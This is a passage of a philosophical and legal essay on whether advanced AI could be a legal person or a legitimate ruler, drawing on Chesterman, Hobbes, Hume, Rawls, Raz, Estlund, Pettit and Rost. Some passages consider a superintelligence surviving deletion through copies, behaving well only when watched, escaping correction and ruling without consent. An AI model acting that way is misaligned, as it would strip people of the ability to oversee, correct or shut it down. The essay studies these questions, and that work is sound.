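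The company is the most familiar and most active of these persons. Its directors speak for it. It pays from its own assets, and shareholders normally lose no more than they invested. Shareholders can vote to wind it up, and a court can close it if it cannot pay its debts. Chesterman describes three theories of what a company is: shorthand for a set of agreements among people, a creation of the state, or something real with interests of its own. The third is close to List's idea of a group agent. Courts have not needed to choose among them. When people use a company to commit fraud, judges can disregard the company's separate legal status and make those people pay.

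Humans act on behalf of idols, rivers and companies that are legal persons. An idol or a river cannot contradict or dismiss the people who represent it. A court that distrusts an idol's representative can appoint another, as the Privy Council proposed. Companies come closest to acting by themselves, but British law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern described a possible exception in 2014. Someone sets up a limited liability company whose founding agreement commits it to do whatever a certain program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The program would then control a legal person that has no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement, but it shows how much the human role depends on details of company law that few people had thought worth defending.

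### When the person is more able than its guardians

Guardians normally act for those who cannot act for themselves. Indian courts often compare a deity to a child for this reason, although its worshippers believe it is far more powerful than the person who manages its affairs. The comparison works because the deity does not address the court, whereas a superintelligence could, and would probably argue its case better than any lawyer there. A guardian's authority over a child ends when the child grows up, so a court would need some other ground, such as danger to the public, to keep a guardian over a machine that reasoned better than the guardian did. Courts do restrict dangerous people, but they usually ask for evidence about the individual, and a machine that had always behaved well could object that there was no such evidence against it.

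Suppose a legislature made the cabinet's water-planning system a legal person and gave it two guardians on the Whanganui model. The system asks them to sign a contract to buy a chain of reservoirs. They must decide whether the purchase serves its interests, but they cannot follow its plans and know little about what its interests are. If they sign whatever it gives them, they still act for it on paper, but in practice it has chosen its own messengers. In Hobbes's terms, the system would have moved from the position of a bridge, whose overseer others appoint, to that of God.

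The wealth of a very capable machine would also be a new problem. Such a machine might have no difficulty paying its victims, whereas lawyers who worry about AI persons often imagine one with no money to pay them. It could earn money for centuries without dying or dividing its estate among heirs. Companies can also last for centuries, but their managers retire and their profits eventually reach human shareholders, while a machine that owned itself would not have to pay dividends to anyone.

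Ending the arrangement might be the hardest part. A court can arrest a ship because every ship eventually has to enter port, but a program with copies in several countries could lose one and keep running elsewhere. Deleting a machine might also be closer to an execution than to winding up a company, if the machine has moral status. A judge could not settle whether it does by deciding whether it is a legal person, since the law has given personhood to things with no moral status and denied it to slaves, who had the same moral status as their owners.

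### Chesterman's case against AI persons

Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, concludes that most states could make AI systems legal persons, but that none has to and none should for now. He divides the possible reasons for granting personhood into *instrumental* ones, which are that it is useful, as with companies, and *inherent* ones, which are that the being deserves it.

His main objection to the instrumental case is that it would let people escape blame. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could say that the car should pay the people it injured, even though the car would own nothing. He also sees little need for legal personhood, because computers already make contracts on behalf of their owners, and the law treats a computer's mistake as its user's, much as it would a slip of the pen. To cover serious harm, he would make AI systems traceable, impose strict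 duties of oversight and require financial security.

Some legal scholars have looked to ancient Rome for a middle course on legal personhood. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*, which gave the master an early form of limited liability. Chesterman answers that states can create such funds today without borrowing from the law of slavery.

The advice to keep humans liable would still mostly work for a system far more capable than its owner. The owner of a tiger has to pay for the harm it does, even if he took every care and could not have predicted the attack. A legislature could likewise make the owner of the water-planning system pay for a failed plan, even if nobody could have checked the plan. This would give the owner a strong reason to deploy the system carefully. Liability would not work if the harm were more than any owner or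 insurer could pay for, which is a real possibility when a plan covers a country's water for fifty years.

Chesterman considers whether AI could merit personhood because of its inherent qualities, and notes that courts have been reluctant to extend their moral community beyond humans. American judges refused to free two captive chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, reasoning that rights come with duties. Critics replied that babies have no duties either. Chesterman would withhold full personhood from AI until a machine demonstrably experiences the world, feels obligation and can explain both what it is doing and why. He thinks no machine has yet shown any evidence of consciousness.

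Chesterman also says that we do not understand consciousness even in ourselves, which makes it difficult to apply as a requirement for personhood. Without an agreed test, a conscious machine and an unconscious one might produce the same evidence. The machine's own testimony would not settle the question, because a system trained on human writing can describe pain fluently whether or not it feels any. Chesterman is right to distrust eloquence. He allows that refusing to recognise a conscious machine might one day look like earlier exclusions of women and slaves, but he gives no way of telling when a machine should be recognised.

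Superintelligence changes the question for him. Licences, liability and penalties all assume that a state can compel obedience, and he calls a "kill switch" a comfort only while machines remain fallible. He sets out four options:

- States could declare that only humans and their institutions may be legal persons.
- They could make it a crime to build self-aware or self-replicating machines.
- They could let machines act for humans in limited fields such as trading, but never in their own name.
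- They could agree on an international charter, so that no country granted or denied recognition in a way that upset the law elsewhere.

The third option is close to what the Emirati cabinet already says about its adviser, and it has the same weakness when people cannot judge the machine's work. The second avoids this problem if it works, but Chesterman doubts that a ban alone would stop the technology from spreading, or that lawyers could define what the ban covers. None of the four options covers what happens once such a machine exists and objects to its category. Chesterman acknowledges this possibility, writing that the question may eventually be whether machines "will recognize us".

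The first three options also treat personhood largely as something a machine either has or lacks, while other writers would split it into separate rights and duties.

### The failure of "electronic persons"

In 2017, Saudi Arabia announced that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen. Chesterman describes Sophia as essentially a chatbot with a silicone face and regards the episode as a publicity stunt. The European Parliament made a more serious proposal in a resolution of 16 February 2017, although Chesterman puts it in the same category. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused.

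In 2018, more than 150 experts in law, robotics and other fields signed an open letter against legal personhood for robots. They argued that a robot's legal status could not be modeled on that of humans, because the robot would then have human rights, or on that of companies, because humans direct companies. They also thought the proposal overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. In 2019, a group advising the European Commission on liability reported that machines did not need legal personality, since existing persons could be held responsible for the harm machines caused. The European Parliament reversed its position in October 2020, stating that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its duties on those who develop, supply and use AI systems.

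The experts' complaint about exaggerated abilities was fair in 2018 but is weaker now. Their point about companies is more convincing today, since an electronic person might have no humans behind it for a court to fine or imprison.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Several American states have gone further and ruled out AI personhood in advance, the first of Chesterman's four options. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah followed in 2024 with a longer list that also covers land, plants, bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects. Judging by these lists, legislators had rivers and lakes in mind at least as much as computers. A Utah court could not grant the Great Salt Lake the legal personhood that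 New Zealand's Parliament gave the Whanganui River.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, which covers only AI, would bar AI systems from owning property, running companies or marrying. It would make their owners or developers responsible for harm the systems cause, and would declare all AI systems "nonsentient". A legislature can make rules about property and marriage, but whether a machine can feel is a question of fact. The declaration would be legally binding in Ohio even if it were false.

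These laws are easy to repeal, and each applies only within its own state. Chesterman expects that if one country made an AI system a legal person, others would probably recognise it too, as they already recognise foreign companies. But Utah's law forbids the state's public bodies to recognise an AI system as a legal person. A Utah farmer who had signed a contract with such a system for water that never arrived would first have to find a human or a company to sue.

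## Sovereignty and the assumption of rough equality

A Utah court can refuse to recognise a machine as a person because the state can overpower anyone within its borders who objects. Since the seventeenth century, many political theorists have explained that power as something people create by agreement. They usually assume that these people are roughly equal in strength and intelligence, and a superintelligence would not fit that assumption.

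### Hobbes on why people need a state

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes admits that some people are stronger or quicker than others, but thinks the differences are too small to matter, because the weakest person can kill the strongest by a secret plot or by joining with others. Leaving aside science, which few people have, he thinks minds are even more equal than bodies. Good judgement comes from experience, which "equal time equally bestows" on people who apply themselves to the same things. As further evidence, he jokes that wisdom must be evenly distributed, since nearly everyone is content with their own share.

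Equality makes life without a government dangerous. When two people of equal ability want the same field, each thinks they can get it. Each fears the other will attack, so the safest course is to attack first. Nobody is strong enough to end the contest by winning it. Hobbes called this a war of everyone against everyone. By war he meant a lasting readiness to fight, even when nobody is fighting, just as bad weather means a tendency to rain over many days.

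People can get out of this war by making *covenants*, agreements in which at least one side promises to do something later. But whoever goes first has no assurance that the other side will follow, and Hobbes wrote that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". So in chapter 17 everyone agrees with everyone else to give up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly. Hobbes called the resulting state a "mortal god". The subjects make their promises only to each other, and the ruler promises them nothing.

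A superintelligence would undermine Hobbes's argument at its first premise, that people are roughly equal. If it thought much faster than people, it would gain more judgement than they do in the same amount of time. People plotting against it would have to deceive a better plotter, and if they destroyed one copy, others would remain. It would therefore have little of the fear that makes Hobbes's people want a state.

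A far more capable agent might also have less reason to keep its word. In chapter 15 of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a "fool" asks why anyone should keep a promise when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes replies that no one can survive by his own strength or wit alone, and that a known promise-breaker can find allies only if they misjudge him. This is a good answer for humans, and it would also apply to a machine that still needed people to run its power stations, but not to one that could manage without them.

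Hobbes also argued that even if nature had made people unequal, they should treat one another as equals, because people who think themselves equal will make peace only on equal terms. He added that when the self-declared wise fight people who distrust their own wisdom, they hardly ever win. The argument gives the stronger party a reason to concede equality only while the weaker party can leave it worse off for refusing.

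John Locke's argument for equality in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) relied less on the power to kill. He thought it obvious that creatures of the same species and rank, born with the same faculties, should be equal unless God clearly set one above another. This argument does not cover a superintelligence, which would belong to no species and might have far greater faculties than humans. Locke also thought that lower ranks of creatures existed for human use, which is an uncomfortable precedent for humans if they were no longer the highest rank.

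### Agreements with beasts, with God and with machines

In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes says that people cannot make covenants with animals, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept an offer. Nor can people make a covenant with God, except through someone he speaks to or a ruler who governs in his name, because otherwise they cannot know whether he has accepted. People who want a state must therefore make it by agreeing with one another.

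Neither reason excludes a machine that talks, since it could understand an offer and tell people that it accepted. But Hobbes thought that when nobody has the power to enforce a covenant, any reasonable new suspicion makes it void, and nobody would have power over both humans and a superintelligence. He also held that promises made out of fear are binding, as when a weaker prince accepts a bad peace from a stronger one. Humans who surrendered to a machine to save their lives would then owe it what they had promised, although they could not compel it to do anything in return. They would keep the right to resist being killed, which Hobbes thought nobody can give up.

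People could also make a machine sovereign by agreeing among themselves, without any promise from the machine. Hobbes wrote only of men and assemblies of men, but this part of his argument requires just a single will that everyone else can submit to.

In chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, Hobbes argued that God has the right to rule because of his "irresistible power", not because he created people. In his view, human rulers need an agreement only because no human has such power. He saw no reason why a man whom nobody could resist should not have ruled everyone at his own discretion.

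Hobbes treated human agreement as a substitute for an irresistible ruler, so on his account a machine that nobody could resist would not need anyone's consent to rule. Most people today would deny that overwhelming power gives anyone a right to rule, but they then need to explain why a ruler should need consent even from people who pose no threat to it.

### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He concluded that humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on us. They would have no rights or property, and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. He would not call this a society, because he thought a society requires some degree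 of equality.

The conclusion follows from Hume's view of the origin of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, he thought natural kindness could not fully explain justice, and that humans had worked together to invent rules of property and promising. Two farmers who leave each other's grain alone, for example, are both better off. Humans would gain nothing from such a bargain with creatures that could never take anything from them.

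Hume thought humans already stood in this relation to animals. He added that the great superiority of Europeans over Native Americans had "tempted" Europeans to imagine that they stood in the same relation to them, and to abandon both justice and humanity. His example shows that a stronger party may exaggerate its superiority, and may stop being kind just when the weaker party has nothing else to rely on.

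If humans were the weak creatures, a superintelligence would, on Hume's account, owe them gentle treatment but not justice. If it wanted a valley for a reservoir, it would have to move the residents considerately, but they could not object that the valley was theirs. Even gentle treatment is uncertain, because it depends on what Hume called "humanity", a feeling that people naturally have for the happiness and suffering of others, and a machine might not have it.

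Some philosophers read Hume more generously. In *The Circumstances of Justice*, Hope (2010) rejects Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum's criticism that Hume's conditions for justice already assume that justice serves mutual advantage. Hope also argues that Hume was concerned narrowly with rules of property. If so, we might owe the creatures some kind of fairness unrelated to property. But Hume wrote that we would be under no restraint of justice towards them at all, so anyone who wants to protect them has to add something to his account.

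### Rawls and justice without equal power

The *circumstances of justice* are the conditions under which questions of justice arise. *The Circumstances of Justice* (Taylor, 2014) defines them as the circumstances that make human cooperation both necessary and possible. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls listed these conditions, drawing largely on Hume. People live in the same territory at the same time, have different aims and face moderate scarcity. They are also roughly similar in physical and mental powers, or at least similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and the others can block anyone's plans if they unite.

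A superintelligence could remove two of these conditions. It might be able to dominate everyone, and it might produce so much that scarcity no longer mattered. If the circumstances of justice are strict requirements, no questions of justice would then arise between it and humans, however badly it treated them.

Other parts of Rawls's theory suggest that justice does not require rough equality. He asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position, so that the strong could not use their strength to get better terms. He also thought justice is owed equally to everyone who can form an idea of a good life and has a sense of justice, and that having more of these capacities does not entitle anyone to more. This is a version of the threshold view that Buchanan defended for enhanced humans. By that standard, a human and a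 superintelligence with a sense of justice would owe each other justice despite the difference in power. Barry argued that Rawls had combined two incompatible theories, one about bargaining for mutual advantage and the other about impartiality.

In a 1990 article, Buchanan distinguished justice as reciprocity, which people owe only to those who can contribute to cooperation, from "subject-centred" justice, which they owe to someone because of that person's needs or other characteristics. Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social-contract theories fail people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals, and proposed starting instead from what each being needs to live with dignity. Taylor likewise rejects the standard accounts of Hobbes, Hume and Rawls because of whom they exclude.

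These critics are persuasive about what the strong owe the weak. A baby has rights although it cannot threaten anyone, and the same would be true of an adult faced with a much more capable machine. But the critics do not explain why the strong would meet these obligations. When a disabled person wins a case against an employer, judges and police at least as powerful as the employer enforce the ruling. Humans with a claim against a superintelligence would have no such enforcer unless another machine of equal ability took their side.

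### Whether the modern state has a place for a god

Hobbes's phrase "mortal god" suggests that the state already resembles a superhuman ruler. In *Political Theology* (1922), the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, claimed that all the important concepts in the modern theory of the state are secularised theological concepts. The all-powerful God became the all-powerful lawgiver. The miracle, in which God interrupts the laws of nature, became the *state of exception*, in which a ruler suspends ordinary law to deal with an emergency. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. He also thought that each age's politics matches its picture of the universe, so thinkers who rejected miracles also wanted a state in which nobody could suspend the law.

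If Schmitt was right that the sovereign's role was modelled on God, people who accepted a superhuman ruler would be returning the concept of sovereignty to something like its original use. Human sovereigns have always fit that role poorly because they die and make mistakes, and a superintelligence might fit it better.

Hans Blumenberg, a German philosopher, disputed this kind of history in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that calling an idea "secularised" treats it as church property that modern people took without permission, and that anyone who makes this claim must show that the idea stayed the same. He thought that people usually kept asking the questions Christianity had raised after they stopped accepting its answers, and that modern thinkers supplied new answers. A sovereign may resemble God simply because jurists needed impressive language for a new office.

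Blumenberg also thought the modern age began partly as a response to the God of late medieval theologians, whose will was so free and hidden that people could not count on the world being arranged for their benefit. So they investigated nature for themselves and relied on their own arrangements. On this account, a superintelligence whose reasons nobody could follow would bring back the difficulty that modern people had tried to escape.

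Schmitt's comparison makes a superhuman ruler easy to imagine, but it is weak evidence that a modern state could accept one. Theologians who believed in an all-powerful God also believed that he was good, and a similar position would not make a machine good. Whatever their origins, most constitutions are now designed for officials who grow old, lose elections and answer to courts.

### UFOs as a test of human sovereignty

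The political scientists Alexander Wendt and Raymond Duvall used Schmitt's definition in *Sovereignty and the UFO* (2008) to argue that a modern state cannot seriously consider a superior non-human presence. For most of history, they point out, people thought gods and nature shared in ruling the world. Today people argue about which humans should be sovereign but assume that only humans can be. Wendt and Duvall think states can demand great loyalty from their citizens partly because of this assumption. They ask whom people would obey if God visibly appeared on earth.

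Wendt and Duvall's evidence is how governments have treated unidentified flying objects. By their count, people had reported more than 100,000 since 1947, and many of the reports came from armed forces. In 1990, two Belgian F-16s chased an object that ground radar had picked up near Brussels, and the defence minister said he could not explain it. Wendt and Duvall argue that nobody has ruled out that some of these objects are alien, though they do not claim that any are. They find it strange that states that readily treat migrants and epidemics as security threats ignore this possibility.

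Wendt and Duvall explain the neglect by three threats that visitors from space would pose. Visitors able to reach the earth might conquer it. Even friendly ones would create pressure for a world government. Most seriously, they might be able to rule, which would undermine the assumption that only humans can. A state could not decide how to treat this possibility without admitting that somebody else might be entitled to decide. On this account, officials "cannot ask the question", so they dismiss the subject without needing to conspire. Wendt and Duvall describe official inquiries such as the American Condon Report of 1969 as essentially "show trials".

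Henry Farrell, a political scientist who later co-wrote the comparison of AI models with markets and bureaucracies, objected on the website Good Authority that Wendt and Duvall offer no direct evidence that ideas about sovereignty caused the neglect. They neither trace how officials made their decisions nor give a history of the taboo. Governments have also declined to act on astrology, or on a published study that claimed transcendental meditation had reduced the fighting in Lebanon, although neither threatens human rule. The obvious shared explanation is that officials think such claims are nonsense. Farrell also pointed out that the United States had spent public money on searching for radio signals from other civilisations, which, on their argument, should have been just as unthinkable.

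Wendt and Duvall had partly anticipated this last objection. They noted that it matters whether aliens might be here or far away, and a civilisation many light years away is not about to govern people on Earth. Farrell's other objections are harder to answer, and later events support him. In June 2021, American intelligence agencies published a review of 144 sightings, mostly by military pilots. They could explain only one, a deflating balloon, and warned that such objects might threaten national security. The Pentagon set up a permanent office for the subject in 2022. In 2023, a NASA panel reported that it saw no reason to conclude that the sightings had an extraterrestrial source, and asked for better data.

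So a government agency had asked the question in public, and Americans went on obeying their government. Wendt and Duvall could reply, as they did when France released its files, that examining individual reports afterwards is not a systematic search. The 2021 review also avoided mentioning aliens and put the cases it could not otherwise classify under "other", which looks a little like a taboo. But if every inquiry counts as either a sham or too small, it is hard to see what evidence could disprove the theory.

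AI provides a better test, because nobody doubts that it exists. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union warned in the Bletchley Declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or unintentional. By 2026, governments were openly discussing superintelligence and even using the term in diplomacy. States can evidently acknowledge that AI might surpass humans and treat it as a security problem.

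A weaker version of Wendt and Duvall's claim still holds. They noted that animal minds do not trouble governments, because animals are safely "beneath" human rule. Officials mostly discuss superintelligence in the same way, as something to own, control or keep from rivals. Farrell thought the article would have worked better as a thought experiment, and the question about God's return works well as one. It becomes less remote if the question is about a machine that runs the hospitals, pensions and water supply instead of God, and an elected government orders people to stop using it.

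### States and companies as artificial agents

The British political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people have already given much of their power to artificial agents, namely states and companies. He takes the idea from Hobbes, who asks in the introduction to *Leviathan* why we should not say that machines driven by springs and wheels, such as watches, have "an artificial life". Hobbes then describes the state as an artificial man, bigger and stronger than a natural one, with sovereignty for its soul and officials for its joints.

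Runciman points out that states and companies need never die and can act on a scale no individual can match. He calls their rise the first "singularity", a word that writers on AI use for the point when machines surpass people. His account resembles List's theory of group agents, but he is more interested in how these agents changed human life and how they will use AI.

Runciman's comparison is a useful reminder that politics has also dealt with unequal parties. A citizen who sues the tax authority faces an opponent with far more money, information and force. People have learned to live with such opponents by dividing their powers, giving them written rules and holding elections. The comparison therefore gives some reason to hope that similar methods could restrain AI.

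The comparison fails because a state's power depends on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers obeying it, and they can stop. In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to go on shooting at demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within days. Hobbes's remark that the weak can defeat the strong by joining together also applies to the state, which he called an artificial man, because the state acts through people. It would not apply to an AI system whose copies did the work and whose machines maintained themselves.

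A human ruler could escape the same limit by replacing soldiers, police and tax collectors, who can refuse orders, with machines. The rough equality that Hobbes described might then end even if no machine became sovereign. If machines had guarded Petrograd in 1917, the tsar would not have depended on soldiers who might refuse to fire.

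## Legitimate authority when the governed cannot follow the reasons

The soldiers of Petrograd could end the tsar's power by refusing orders, but their refusal did not settle whether he had ever had a right to it. Similarly, a superintelligence that people obeyed would have what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls *de facto* authority, but it is less clear whether deciding better than any human could give it a right to rule.

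### Raz and the better decision-maker

The strongest case for such a right comes from the Israeli legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority must serve the people it governs.

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions for legitimate authority. First, people must act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by deciding for themselves. Second, acting well in the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself, which might exclude choices such as a husband or a career. Third, the authority must reach its orders by trying to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it governs.

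*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who wants the club to run well has reason to obey, because the board can judge better than she can what that takes. The ban replaces her own reasons for and against the toys rather than being weighed alongside them. The example does not depend on the board being human.

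Suppose a country has to make a hundred decisions about its water. People would get 70 right on their own and the water-planning system would get 95 right, so people would gain 25 correct decisions by always following it. They would gain nothing by obeying it only when they agreed with it, because they would then do what they would have done anyway. Since the system makes only five mistakes, there are at most five decisions that people would get right and it would get wrong, but at least 25 that it would get right and they would get wrong. Unless people can tell these cases apart, they do best to let the system's decisions replace their own, as Raz recommends.

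But they would need to know that the figure is 95. Suppose half the decisions are easy, meaning people can check afterwards whether the choice was right, and half are hard, meaning they cannot. Another system might do equally well on the easy decisions and badly on the hard ones.

| Who decides | Easy decisions right (of 50) | Hard decisions right (of 50) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 45 | 25 | 70 |
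| Good system | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Bad system | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Either system on easy decisions, people on hard ones | 50 | 25 | 75 |

People would see both systems get 50 out of 50 easy decisions right. Overall, the good system would give them 25 more correct decisions than they would make alone, and the bad one five fewer. To be safe, they could follow the system on easy decisions and make the hard ones themselves, but they would then give up 20 of the 25 extra correct decisions they would have gained from the good system.

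A perfect record on easy decisions is still some evidence about hard ones. Patients reasonably expect a surgeon who does routine operations well to be better than average at difficult ones. The inference is weaker for a machine, which might behave well only when it expects someone to check. The totals also give every decision equal weight. If one of the good system's five mistakes emptied the reservoirs for a year, the country might have done better with 30 small mistakes of its own.

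In a 2006 passage that Kirby quotes, Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects". Under this requirement, the good system would have authority over the easy decisions but not the hard ones, even though people would do better to follow it on both. Kirby thinks Raz has to choose whether to keep the requirement. If he keeps it, people who obey are still relying on their own judgement about whom to obey. But Kirby argues that Raz's defence of governments that promote a true idea of the good life works only without it. If the requirement is dropped, the good system has a right to make the hard decisions and the bad one does not, but nobody can tell which is in charge.

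Viehoff describes a similar limit in *Authority and Expertise*. He thinks the only plausible argument for giving experts authority is that they make up for other people's unreliability, and that this argument fails if a policy of obeying experts creates much the same problem. People who cannot judge hard decisions about water are also likely to be bad at judging which machine makes those decisions well.

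Placani adds that people may be unable to settle what counts as acting better on their reasons. The numerical example assumes that every decision has a right answer. If a reservoir supplies a city cheaply but floods a valley where two thousand people live, citizens may never agree on whether building it is one of the 95. She also argues that meeting Raz's main condition gives people a reason only to act as if an authority were legitimate, not to believe that it is. This would fit the cabinet's position fairly well, since ministers could adopt the water plan as a working assumption without believing that the machine had a right to their obedience.

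### Estlund on experts and bosses

Even if everyone could see the figure of 95, the American philosopher David Estlund would deny that it gave the system a right to rule. In *Estlund on Epistocracy*, Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the argument Estlund opposes, which is that political questions have true answers, a small group knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that only a few people know them. Estlund instead rejects the step from knowing to ruling, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

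One of Estlund's examples is religion. If knowing best were enough and Catholicism were true, Catholics would have a right to govern everyone else, including people who had honestly concluded that it was false. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, adds that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not the doctor's skill.

Estlund requires authority to have a justification that all *qualified* points of view could accept. The objections of people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who think their race should rule others, do not count, but a mistaken view can still qualify. He applied this test to proposals to give economists or graduates more votes. Researchers can correct for known differences, such as race and class, but educated people might share other biases that nobody has identified. Suspecting this would not be unreasonable,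 and for Estlund that is enough to defeat the proposals, whether or not the suspicion is true. Citizens could reasonably suspect a machine of favouring the company that built it, even though it has no class or religion.

Accuracy still matters to Estlund, since otherwise a government could replace elections with coin flips, which are equally fair. He compares democracy to trial by jury. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he thinks the jury was wrong. The verdict binds him, even if another method would be more accurate, because juries tend to get things right and this can be accepted from every qualified point of view.

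The line between qualified and disqualified views is hard to draw. No reasonable person now denies that computers play chess better than people. If a machine had visibly succeeded at supplying water for fifty years, it might be just as unreasonable to deny that it was better at that too. Estlund could reply that political decisions are usually also moral ones, so people can accept that the machine is better at supplying water and still doubt its judgement about whose valley to flood for a reservoir. His objection is weakest where a decision is purely technical.

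Landa and Pevnick (2019) argue that a representative democracy that works well already produces a kind of rule by the better informed, without inviting objections like Estlund's, so countries don't have to choose between democracy and rule by those who know. Voters can elect people who know more than they do without first agreeing on who the experts are. A parliament that appointed a machine might claim the same advantage, but only if it could dismiss the machine as voters dismiss a government.

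### Pettit's kind master

Control of this sort is central to the political theory of Philip Pettit, List's co-author on group agents. For Pettit, being free means having no master. In an interview with Persuasion, he traced the idea to the Romans, who used the image of a slave who can do as he likes all day, but only because his kind master lets him. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) writes that for the Romans a slave lacked freedom completely, however much latitude the master gave. In modern versions of the theory, one party *dominates* another if it can interfere in the other's choices and the other cannot control this, even if the first never interferes.

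By Pettit's standard, a superintelligence could therefore make only wise and generous decisions and still leave the people under it unfree, just as a slave with a good master is still a slave. Building a machine that shares human values, as many AI researchers hope to do, would not make people free unless something outside the machine could hold it to those values.

Critics object that this standard leaves nobody free, because enough of a person's neighbours could always join together to enslave him. Pettit can answer that scattered neighbours are not a single agent and would first have to organise. That answer would not apply to a superintelligence, whose copies might act together from the start.

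In Pettit's theory, the more people are dominated, the less free they are. It can still be reasonable to trade some freedom for something else. A country facing famine might reasonably accept a machine that could feed it, and its citizens could use Pettit's argument to understand what they were giving up.

### Rawls and reasons that citizens can follow

Rawls's test for legitimacy is public reason. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026, preprint) takes this to require justifications that citizens can follow. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas added the requirement that laws come out of discussion among free and equal citizens. A machine might fail this requirement even if it explained itself perfectly, because it would be handing down conclusions from outside the discussion.

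A plan nobody can follow seems to fail Rawls's test, but the reason people cannot follow it matters. Rost distinguishes *opacity*, where people lack the tools or permission to examine the reasoning, from *incomprehensibility*, where human minds could not follow it even with full access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case of opacity, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let it determine a sentence. Later research found COMPAS no more accurate than untrained volunteers. Publishing the method would have ended the secrecy, but publication would not help when the reasoning is incomprehensible.

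Rawls applied public reason mainly to constitutional essentials and basic justice. Citizens may therefore not need to follow the reasons for every contract in a water plan, but they would need to follow the reasons for giving the machine the job and for any decision that affected their basic rights.

### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure for making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it. He thinks growing reliance on computer programs threatens legitimacy because it makes both harder. He uses *algocracy* for a system in which programs structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. His concern is ordinary programs, such as one that chooses whose taxes to audit, rather than machines that seize power. In his view, telling taxpayers that the program finds likely cheats is not enough, and they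 must be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though not every line of code.

Danaher illustrates the danger with Amazon warehouses where a program assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. The arrangement seems to make the warehouse more efficient, and workers understand its purpose, but they can no longer find anything without the program. He fears that public administration could reach a similar state through a series of sensible steps.

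Danaher does not want governments to scrap such programs, because they often produce better results and might reduce human bias. He looks for ways to keep people involved, though he doubts that any one of them would be enough. One is to give every citizen an AI assistant. He points to chess, where teams of one human and one computer were then playing the best games. Top-ranked players could weaken these teams by second-guessing the computer. People who overrule the water-planning system would likewise reject correct decisions, so citizens might benefit most from an assistant if they contributed as little as possible.

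*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that Danaher's argument is too simple, because opacity makes a decision illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. A secret tax formula, for example, might stop someone from appealing against a mistake. The paper adds that machines do not seem to have duties of this kind. This is a useful correction, but the officials who put a machine in charge have a duty to explain its decisions even if the machine has none.

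*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) considers when people will recognise an authority, not whether it has a right to rule. It argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary if nobody can justify them in terms people understand, and that people also want to know who made a decision and how to have it reconsidered. A persuasive machine could win recognition by offering convincing explanations and a polite appeals service, even if it did not meet Rawls's or Pettit's conditions.

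### Rost's test of a superhuman authority

Rost argues that these theories all assume what he calls *cognitive comparability*, a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and the minds of the governed. Rawls's citizens must be able to follow a justification, Pettit's must be able to recognise arbitrary interference, and Raz's must be able to judge a record. Rost runs an organisation that studies how to govern advanced AI, which he declares as a competing interest.

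Rost imagines a superintelligence with authority over one limited task, such as checking that countries keep a treaty. Humans can override it under a constitution and must renew its mandate periodically. He also assumes it at least tries to do its job, so the problems he finds do not depend on malice. He sets six requirements and tests each on an existing arrangement, usually one run by unelected officials, before applying it to the superintelligence.

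| Requirement | Existing case | What Rost found there | Result for a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS in sentencing | Secrecy weakened legitimacy, but judges could still use their own judgement | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Legislators can assess results, question officials and replace them | Failure that technical progress might fix |
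| Corrigibility (people can correct it or shut it down) | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Limits held only while others could enforce them | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Non-domination | European Commission | Governments, parliament and courts act as checks, but some domination remains | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity (it does only what lower levels cannot) | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Parliaments can force a review but not a withdrawal | Structural failure open to better design |
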